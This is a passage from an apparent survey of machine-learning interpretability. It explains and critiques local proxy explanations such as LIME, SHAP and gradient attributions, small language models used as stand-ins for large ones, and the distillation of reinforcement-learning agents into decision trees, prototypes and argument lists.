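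In one example, Google's Inception network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" with 0.24. LIME's explanation for the wrong label highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Explanations can also show that a classifier is right for bad reasons. A text classifier (not a neural network) distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME gave large weights to words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

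To check whether LIME finds the right features, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to classifiers that people could already read, each of which used at most ten words to classify any review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of these words. This is encouraging, but deep networks usually have no such list to check against, so the test doesn't show how well LIME works on the models that people most need it for.

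Each explanation covers only one decision. For a broader view, Ribeiro and colleagues also select a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible. These explanations are still local proxies, and they provide no rule for inputs that fall between the selected ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a review is positive, and someone wants to know why it gave 0.8 to the review "not bad". The review has two words, so there are only four copies to try. The last column shows the best linear proxy when all four copies have equal weight.

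| Words present | Network | Linear proxy |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.325 |

In this simple case, the weight of a word is the average change in the network's output when the word is added. Adding "not" raises the output by 0.7 if "bad" is present and by nothing if it is absent, so its weight is 0.35. Adding "bad" raises the output by 0.3 after "not" but lowers it by 0.4 otherwise, so its weight is (0.3 − 0.4)/2 = −0.05. The proxy is therefore

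$$g=0.325+0.35\times\text{not}-0.05\times\text{bad}$$

The linear model is wrong by 0.175 on every row, and its R² is about 0.5. No linear model can do better, because it has only one weight for "bad", and the word's effect reverses when "not" comes before it. The weight of −0.05 is the average of two large effects that nearly cancel out. Someone who read only the weights would wrongly conclude that "bad" hardly matters. A decision tree that tests both words would match all four rows exactly.

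The weights also depend on the kernel. Suppose the original has a weight of 1, the copies with one word missing have 0.5, and the empty copy has 0.1. The best proxy now gives "not" a weight of 0.56 and "bad" a weight of 0.16. "Bad" has changed from slightly negative to clearly positive, although the network is the same. The narrower kernel puts more emphasis on the effect of removing "bad" from "not bad", which lowers the score.

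### Kernel SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME chooses its weights by rule of thumb. They proposed Kernel SHAP, which fits the same kind of linear model but with weights that make its coefficients equal to the Shapley values. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players.

The Shapley value of each part of an input is the change in output when that part is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time. If "not" comes first, it contributes 0 and "bad" contributes 0.3. If "bad" comes first, it contributes −0.4 and "not" contributes 0.7. The averages are 0.35 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", the same as in the proxy with equal weights.

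Lundberg and Lee show that only these values meet three conditions. The scores and a constant must add up to the network's output for the input. A part that is missing from the input must score zero. And if the network changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, its score must not fall. The weights that produce these values are

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

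where *M* is the number of parts and |*z′*| is the number switched on. With four parts, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two has 0.125. A nearly empty input therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. The weight is infinite for the complete input and for the empty one, which forces the proxy to match the network on both.

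This exact match can make the proxy look more faithful than it is. In the example, Kernel SHAP's proxy has a constant of 0.5 instead of 0.325. It gives exactly 0.8 for "not bad" and 0.5 for the empty review, but it gives 0.85 for "not" and 0.45 for "bad", both 0.35 too high. Its R² on the four rows is only 0.01, although it has the same two weights as the proxy that scored 0.5.

### Where local proxies go wrong

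LIME has no obviously correct kernel width. Its default is ¾√*n* for *n* features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu consider too wide to be local (*Beyond Linear Surrogates*, 2025). LIME also draws samples from the whole range of the data and gives distant ones less weight, so few samples may be close to the input. Their method, HF-LIME, draws samples from a ball around the input. It also replaces the linear model with a sum of hinge functions, each of which is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, so the proxy can bend. An earlier method, LEMON, samples from a ball but keeps the linear model.

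The table shows the results for a network with three hidden layers that classifies wines by 13 measurements. The scores are the root mean squared error between the proxy's probabilities and the network's, so lower is better.

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
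| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, so LIME's proxy was close to useless here at the default width and worse than guessing at a width of 4. Across the datasets and models that Shrestha and colleagues tried, HF-LIME's error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's and 32 per cent lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47 per cent lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement probably comes from better sampling rather than from the more flexible model. The test points came from the same kind of ball as the samples for LEMON and HF-LIME, which may favour these two methods.

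All three methods do best at the smallest width, because most functions are nearly linear over a small enough range. But a proxy that is accurate only for tiny changes to a wine's measurements may not explain why the network chose one label over another. A good fidelity score therefore means little without the size of the neighbourhood it was measured in.

Another way to improve fidelity is to change the proxy but keep LIME's sampling. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* compares linear models, ordinary trees and soft trees as local proxies for a network with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² on five of the paper's eight datasets, along with the stability, which is the average cosine similarity between explanations of the same input from repeated runs. A stability of 1 means the features had the same relative weights in every run.

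| Dataset | R², linear | R², ordinary tree | R², soft tree | Stability, linear | Stability, soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |

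Soft trees had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets, and the linear model had the highest on Ames Housing. On Wine, Digits and Covertype, none of the proxies reached a fidelity of 0.7, so all of them missed much of the network's behavior even close to the input.

LIME samples at random, so two runs can produce different explanations. The paper repeats the common criticism that this makes LIME unstable, but its own linear proxies scored at least 0.98 for stability on every dataset. Soft trees were less stable, especially on Digits. The paper argues that this variation reflects their ability to pick up finer patterns, but it is still a drawback for someone who sees only one run. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful to the network. On California Housing, the linear proxy gave almost exactly the same poor explanation every time.

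Neither more flexible proxies nor smaller neighbourhoods solve the problem of unrealistic samples. A photograph with grey patches, or a review with half its words missing, is out of distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the network was trained on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that the network's score may drop on such an image because the image is unlike the training data, not because the missing part was important. A proxy can match the network closely on inputs that never occur in practice. Shrestha and colleagues mention variants of LIME that account for dependence between features, or use a generative model to produce more realistic copies. Their own ball-shaped neighbourhood does neither, so it can still contain unlikely combinations of values.

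The choice of parts can also hide the reason for a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so switching patches on and off cannot reveal its effect.

### Four ways to score features

A feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to one output. The weights of a LIME proxy are one example. Other methods calculate scores from the network without explicitly fitting a model, and four of them are especially common.

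Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how far the output drops. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the network's probability for the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the network's top label to "tennis ball". For the review "not bad", covering "not" lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Covering "bad" lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5, so "bad" scores 0.3.

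Gradient saliency measures how quickly the output would change if a feature changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated the derivative of the score *S* for a class with respect to every pixel, and took its size as the importance of the pixel. This takes only one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, whereas LIME has to run the network thousands of times. They justified the method by approximating the network near an image *I*<sub>0</sub> with a linear function:

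$$S(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Gradient saliency has always been a kind of local linear proxy. It covers only the smallest possible neighbourhood of the input, so it can miss a feature's contribution when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that computes *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only feature and is entirely responsible for the output.

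Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline *x′*, such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies the average for each feature by the change in that feature:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1. This equals *f*(2) − *f*(0), because integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

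Shapley values also add up to this difference but can divide it differently. Suppose *f* returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 1/2 to each number, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

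SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness of gradients. Maps of gradient saliency often look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem to be scattered at random. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient for a pixel could change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They therefore added random noise to the image several times and averaged the resulting maps:

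$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here *M* is the gradient map and *ε<sub>k</sub>* is the noise in the *k*th copy. The maps looked best when *σ* was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, partly because no one knows what the correct map is. They acknowledge that the speckles might accurately show how the network decides. If so, smoothing would make the map clearer but less faithful.

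Sundararajan and colleagues also require an attribution method to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, even if they compute it differently. Plain gradients and integrated gradients both meet this requirement, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the output depends on the input. But a network and a proxy that matches it perfectly will then get the same scores even if their internal steps differ, so these scores are no evidence of mechanistic faithfulness.

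### Attributions as linear proxies

Although the four methods look quite different, each can be seen as fitting a linear model. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, showed this using a measure that they call infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\Phi-\left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

When a random change *I* is subtracted from the input *x*, the list of attribution scores Φ predicts that the output will drop by *I*<sup>⊤</sup>Φ, the sum of each score times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted drop and the real one. It is also the squared error of the linear model *g*(*x* − *I*) = *f*(*x*) − *I*<sup>⊤</sup>Φ, which always matches the network *f* at *x* itself. The attribution scores are the weights of this proxy, and the changes *I* define its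 neighbourhood.

Yeh and colleagues proved that different choices of *I* make different methods optimal. If each change is a tiny step in a single feature, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If each change removes one whole feature, occlusion is optimal. If the changes remove groups of features with the probabilities that Lundberg and Lee use, the Shapley values are optimal. If the only change is a jump to one fixed baseline, any complete attribution is optimal, including integrated gradients. In the last three cases, multiplying the weights by the size of the features or of the change gives the usual scores.

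The example of "not bad" shows how much the neighbourhood matters. The network is the same in every row.

| Copies that the proxy has to match | Weight of "not" | Weight of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| All four, equally | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| All four, with more weight on the closer ones | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Only "not bad" and the copies with one word removed | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The last row is occlusion. It perfectly predicts the effect of removing either word alone, so its infidelity for those changes is zero. But it predicts that removing both words will lower the output by 1.0, when the real drop is 0.3.

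*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still treats the scores as a prediction of how the output will change. Yeh and colleagues also used their measure to design new attributions. They argue that removing random pixels from an image is not very meaningful, because the surrounding pixels still show most of what was there, so they remove square patches instead. A second measure, sensitivity, records how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They point out that an explanation that never changes would score best on this measure but would be useless.

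Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended the idea to eight methods, which differ only in their neighbourhood and in how they measure the error of the linear model. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion compare outputs. The gradient methods compare slopes, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left\|\nabla f(x+\xi)-w\right\|^2$$

where *ξ* is random noise and *w* is the list of weights. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the best *w* is simply the average of the network's gradients over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to nothing, the average becomes the plain gradient. If the copies are instead scaled-down versions of the input, between zero and full strength, the same approach produces integrated gradients. Some popular methods do not fit the scheme, including Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, so it is not a theory of all attributions.

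Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be good in every neighbourhood. If the linear model that comes closest to the network over all inputs has a largest error of *d*, then any linear explanation, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least *d* in another. In the review example, *d* is 0.175. Occlusion has no error on the copies with one word missing, but its proxy gives −0.2 for the empty review, where the network gives 0.5. Two methods that disagree about the same decision may therefore each be accurate for a different set of changes to the input, and which explanation is best depends on which changes matter.

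They suggest choosing a method that would recover the network exactly if the network were a linear model. They also criticise LIME on two practical points. Its proxy takes ones and zeros while the network may take continuous numbers, so the two are not strictly functions of the same input. To their knowledge, LIME's implementations also don't hold back any samples for validation, so the proxy can overfit when there are few samples.

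How much an explanation at one input can reveal about other inputs depends on what kind of function the network computes, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves. Suppose an auditor knows the network's output and gradient at one input. If the network could be any polynomial, the auditor can infer nothing about its labels elsewhere, because some polynomial has the same output and gradient at that input and any chosen labels at any finite list of others. If the gradients are bounded and change smoothly, however, the explanation does narrow down how the network can behave. Smilkov and colleagues saw sharp changes in the gradients of an image classifier, which suggests that real networks may not be smooth enough for this to help much.

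### Small language models as stand-ins for large ones

Perturbation methods such as LIME are expensive for large language models. One explanation typically takes about 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 answers takes about 50,000. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), reports that this would cost more than 100 dollars with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper proposes running LIME or Kernel SHAP on a small, cheap language model and using the result to explain the large one. The small model is a proxy only in a loose sense, because it is too complicated to read and nobody has fitted it to the large model. Only the linear model that LIME fits to the small model's answers is readable.

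Whether this works depends on how similarly the two models behave, so Liu and colleagues screen the small model in two steps. The first step tests it on a whole task. They take up to 50 inputs on which both models give the same answer, and produce one explanation from each model. They then measure how often each explanation's linear model gives the same answer as the large model on altered copies of the input. For input *i*, they calculate

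$$d_i=q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i)-0.9\,q_{\text{direct}}(x_i)$$

where *q* is the fidelity of the explanation from the small model or directly from the large one. The small model passes if a statistical test shows, at a confidence level of 99 per cent, that the average of *d* is above zero. For example, if direct explanations match the large model on 80 per cent of the copies, those from the small model have to match it on more than 72 per cent.

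The second step happens each time someone wants an explanation. If the two models give the same answer for the input, the small model provides the explanation. If they differ, the method queries the large model instead.

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models with between 0.5 and 685 billion parameters. Explanations from suitable small models had over 90 per cent of the fidelity of those made by querying the large model directly, at about 11 per cent of the cost. The cost figure is based on the best results for GPT-4o, the most expensive target, with the small models running on local hardware. For LIME, the cost was about 7 per cent of the direct method's for classifying film reviews by sentiment, 9 per cent for answering factual questions and 18 per cent for multiple-choice exam questions. The saving is smaller when the small and large models often disagree, because each disagreement requires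 a full set of queries to the large model.

On average, 98.9 per cent of the cases that the first screening step approved met the 90 per cent threshold. With LIME, the step also rejected 20 to 24 per cent of the cases that would have met the threshold, but this matters less when there are several models to try that take little compute.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations were useful for changing the large model's behaviour. In one test, they used the explanations to choose which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90 per cent of its original performance. With explanations from small models, they could shorten the prompts about 92 per cent as much as with direct ones. In another test, they added misleading examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy on sentiment fell below 80 per cent, then deleted the examples that the explanations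 scored as harmful. Accuracy rose to 94.0 per cent with the small model's explanations, 94.2 per cent with direct ones, and 87.1 per cent when they deleted examples at random. These results are stronger evidence than the fidelity scores alone, because they show that the small model identified examples that affected the large one.

However, the screening cannot guarantee that an individual explanation is right. The check on each input compares only the models' answers, and Chlenski and colleagues found that language models agree more on their answers than on which sentences they rely on. The check on the task measures only average fidelity. Its threshold is also relative, so a small model can pass even if LIME's direct explanations of the large model are poor.

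Liu and colleagues expect small models to be worse stand-ins for large ones on tasks that need complex reasoning, so their method would have to query the large model more often and would save less. All 12 models date from 2024, and the gap may be wider for the strongest 2026 models, which can solve many problems that small models cannot.

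## How is the policy of a trained agent copied into a simpler one?

An agent is harder to copy than a bank's loan network because its actions affect which states it meets next, while the network's decisions don't affect who applies next. Suppose a researcher records a Pac-Man agent and fits a decision tree to its moves. All the recorded states come from the agent's own play. If the tree then plays by itself and takes one wrong turn, it may reach a state that the agent never reached. The tree was not fitted to such states, so it is more likely to make another mistake there and drift further from the recorded ones.

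The problem matters when the tree replaces the agent, or when someone uses the tree to work out what would happen over a whole game. It doesn't arise if the agent keeps playing and the tree only predicts its next move.

### How small errors compound

A copy that picks the wrong action with probability *ε* in the states that the original visits can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over *T* steps, rather than the *Tε* one might expect (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*).

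*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple argument for the square. The copy makes its first error at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)<sup>t−1</sup>. If it is completely lost from then on, it loses that step and all the later ones, which is *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding this up over every possible *t* gives the expected number of lost steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)=T-\frac{(1-\epsilon)\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^{T}\right)}{\epsilon}$$

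The table compares this with a copy that recovers immediately after each mistake.

| Steps in the episode | Recovers at once, 99% fidelity | Never recovers, 99% fidelity | Never recovers, 99.9% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 368 |

At 99.9 per cent fidelity, lengthening the episode from 10 to 100 steps increases the loss about 90-fold. Most real tasks fall between the two extremes. Ross and colleagues mention a case in which a classifier predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, so a second error can undo the first. With an error rate of 1 per cent, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

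They also saw the problem in practice. They trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. More laps of training data didn't reduce the number of times it fell off the track, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

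Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the copy play and has the expert label each state the copy reaches with the action the expert would have taken. It adds these labels to the data, fits a new copy to everything collected so far, and repeats. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. Labeling is tedious for a human expert, but a trained network can label any number of states.

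DAgger reduces the bound from *T*²*ε* to about *uTε*, where *u* is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. *u* is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as *T* if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, and then the guarantee is no better than *T*²*ε*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions, no method can avoid quadratic growth in *T* in the worst case, even if it can query the expert.

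### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. DAgger treats all wrong actions alike, but a network trained by reinforcement learning often also provides Q-values, which indicate how much each mistake would cost. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses them to decide which states the tree most needs to get right. Each round has four steps:

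1. The current tree plays several games, and VIPER records the states it reaches. In the first round the network plays instead.
2. VIPER labels each state with the network's action and adds it to the states from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a new sample from this collection, choosing states more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. It fits a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

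After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation. In the third step, the probability of drawing a state *s* is proportional to

$$\tilde\ell(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the Q-value of the action that the network takes and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. Suppose Pac-Man can go north or west, with Q-values of 18.1 and 9. The state has a weight of 9.1. If a ghost waits in the west and lowers that Q-value to 0, the weight rises to 18.1, so VIPER draws the state about twice as often. If both moves are worth 18.1, the weight is zero and VIPER ignores the state. The weight always assumes the worst action, even if a tree would be unlikely to choose it, so it can exaggerate how much a state matters.

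Bastani and colleagues mostly judged their trees by the reward they earned.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three rewards are the highest possible. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

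In Atari Pong, the network takes the screen image as input, while the tree takes a few precomputed numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. The tree therefore doesn't show how the network finds the ball in the image.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. They tried to prove that the 31-node tree, which had a perfect average reward over 50 games, never loses at simplified Pong. Instead, they found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position. They corrected the tree by adding a node at the top, and then proved that it never loses. The proof covers only the corrected tree, so it can't show that the network is safe.

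### Matching the actions and earning the reward

A copied policy can be scored on its fidelity to the original network and on the reward it earns when it plays by itself. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which these scores are almost exact opposites. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor, with a turning near the left end that leads to a large reward and a very slightly smaller reward at the right end. The network goes left and takes the turning. A copy that always goes left differs from the network only at the turning, so its fidelity approaches 100 per cent as the corridor gets longer, but it walks past the turning and earns nothing. Another copy, which always goes right, earns nearly the full reward even though it differs from the network almost everywhere.

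The scores also diverge in real experiments. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a logistic regression matched a Ms. Pac-Man agent in 82.9 per cent of states but played badly. A tree copied from an agent for another Atari game, RoadRunner, had a fidelity of only 54.7 per cent but played better than the agent.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) used a decision tree with 199 nodes to copy a neural network that prevents overloads in a small simulated power grid by switching connections. The tree was fitted to the network's actions in stressed states, where at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit. It chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of the test states, but earned 23.3 per cent more reward than the network. It kept the grid running for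 the full three simulated weeks (6,048 steps) in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

One reason may be that most of the mismatches were mild, since the tree's choice was among the network's top three actions in 99.9 per cent of states. Dmitruka and Freivalds also point out that the network had not finished learning and chose partly at random, while the tree always makes the same choice in the same state. The network also relied heavily on two of its 219 possible actions, so a small tree could reproduce much of its behaviour.

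Although this tree is successful, it explains the network poorly. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input feature to see how much each policy depended on it. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the parts of the grid were connected. They acknowledge that this test can mislead when features are correlated. Still, an engineer who read the tree to find out why the network had acted would probably identify the wrong features.

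A proxy can also have high fidelity without explaining anything. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded 1,000 episodes per game and fitted trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to the agents' actions. Trees generally did best and linear regression worst. But one of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout its recordings, so a proxy that always gives that action would match it perfectly. Their proxies for Atari games are also less readable than they look, because the rules refer to 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen.

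How much reward a tree loses depends heavily on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) copied networks for ten control tasks into trees with a maximum size of 1,024. Five of the results show the range:

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
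| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The two large losses were on simulated robots that have to coordinate several joints. These results fit the criticism in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) that a copied tree performs poorly whenever no tree can approximate the network well. A larger tree might close the gap but would be harder to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports that, in a team of communicating agents, each agent's tree had about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. A program can check trees of this size, but they are too large for almost anyone to read in full.

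Some tasks need far fewer nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) used trees with 3 to 31 decision nodes. With enough nodes, trees that could grow deeper on one side than the other generally came closer to the network's reward than balanced trees with the same number.

### Prototypes and arguments

Trees need features that people can understand, which a raw game screen doesn't provide. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains an action by comparing the current screen with a small set of typical screens, called prototypes, taken from recordings of the agent. For example, when Mario stands in front of a pipe, the screen may resemble prototypes in which the agent jumped over a pipe or a hole.

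ProtoX first converts each screen into a list of numbers. It learns to give similar lists to screens that are close together in time and have the same action. If *d* is the distance between two lists, their similarity is exp(−0.05*d*), which is 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.08 at a distance of 50. Each prototype has a learned weight for or against each action. For each action, ProtoX multiplies the screen's similarity to each prototype by that prototype's weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the action with the highest total.

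The prototype-based model of Ragodos and colleagues chose the same action as the agents in 93 to 96 per cent of test states on Pong, Seaquest and two levels of Super Mario Bros., with between 12 and 42 prototypes per game. VIPER's trees, using features that Ragodos and colleagues extracted from the games, matched the agents in only 45 per cent of states on Pong and 31 per cent on Seaquest. This comparison may be a little unfair to VIPER, which is designed to neglect states where the choice of action hardly matters.

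An agent often takes the same action on consecutive screens, so a proxy can score well just by repeating the previous action. Ragodos and colleagues therefore also tested ProtoX on states where the agent had just changed its action. Fidelity fell to 84 per cent on Pong and 87 per cent on Seaquest. All these states came from the agents' own play, so the scores don't measure how well ProtoX would play by itself.

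Ragodos and colleagues also trained a bad Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the moment before the collision to a harmless screen from the start of the level, and a map of the important areas highlighted only the sky. They concluded that the agent looks only at the sky. But the map measures how ProtoX compares two screens, so it is evidence about the proxy, and the agent might have ignored the enemy for a different reason.

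*MARLeME* (Kazhdan, Shams and Liò, 2020) copies teams of agents into ranked lists of arguments. Each argument recommends an action under some condition, such as "if you are the closest player to the ball holder, tackle the ball". Two arguments conflict if they recommend different actions to one agent or the same action to two agents, and the higher-ranked one wins. Researchers write the arguments, and MARLeME learns the ranking from recordings of the agents' behaviour. Whenever two arguments apply and only one recommends what the agent did, that one gains a point over the other.

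Researchers tested MARLeME on a simulated football game in which three players try to take the ball from four others. The top argument for all three was to tackle the ball when closest to it. After that, the second player mostly marked the third opponent and the third player marked the fourth. This account of how the team divides its work is clear, but it is less reliable for the second player, whose copy had a fidelity of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for the first and 0.84 for the third. The copies took an average of 10.7 seconds to win the ball, compared with 9.6 for the originals. MARLeME can describe a strategy only in terms of the arguments that researchers supply, so it would miss a tactic they hadn't thought of.

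### Heat maps and the stories people tell about them

Many researchers interpret an agent without copying its policy. They apply an attribution method to its network, display the scores as a heat map over the screen, and infer from the bright areas what the agent is doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims of this kind from 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

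Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations on agents that play the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. Blurring or covering pixels creates unrealistic screens, so they used a version of the games that let them move objects or change the score. They then drew new heat maps of the resulting screens.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and heat maps can light up around it. Atrey and colleagues tested whether this meant that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, in which case the bright area should move with the tunnel. When they shifted the bricks to the left, the area around the tunnel became fainter, and when they shifted them to the right, it became brighter. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. Because the brightness depended on where the tunnel was, it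 wasn't good evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

In the maps for Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The agent may have used the score to track its position along a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or setting it to random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but showed almost nothing about how the agent used it.

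The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached. The recorded data showed no consistent relationship between distance and brightness. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation was no stronger than 0.063 for any of the five.

They tried three kinds of heat map and recommend using them only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test. Their experiments show how easily people can read a plausible strategy into a heat map, but they cover only three explanations in two games, with a single training method, so they don't show how often such explanations fail in general. Heat maps also don't predict actions, so they can't be scored for fidelity.

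### A network that reconstructs its own actions

Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, made an explanation that does predict actions. They designed an agent whose network stores 20 "keys" for each action. A key is a list of 256 numbers that stands for a type of situation, and each key has a fixed value between −25 and 25. The network converts the current screen into a list of the same length and compares it with the keys for each action. Closer keys get more weight, and the weights add up to 1. The Q-value of an action is the weighted average of the values:

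$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i^a(s)\,v_i$$
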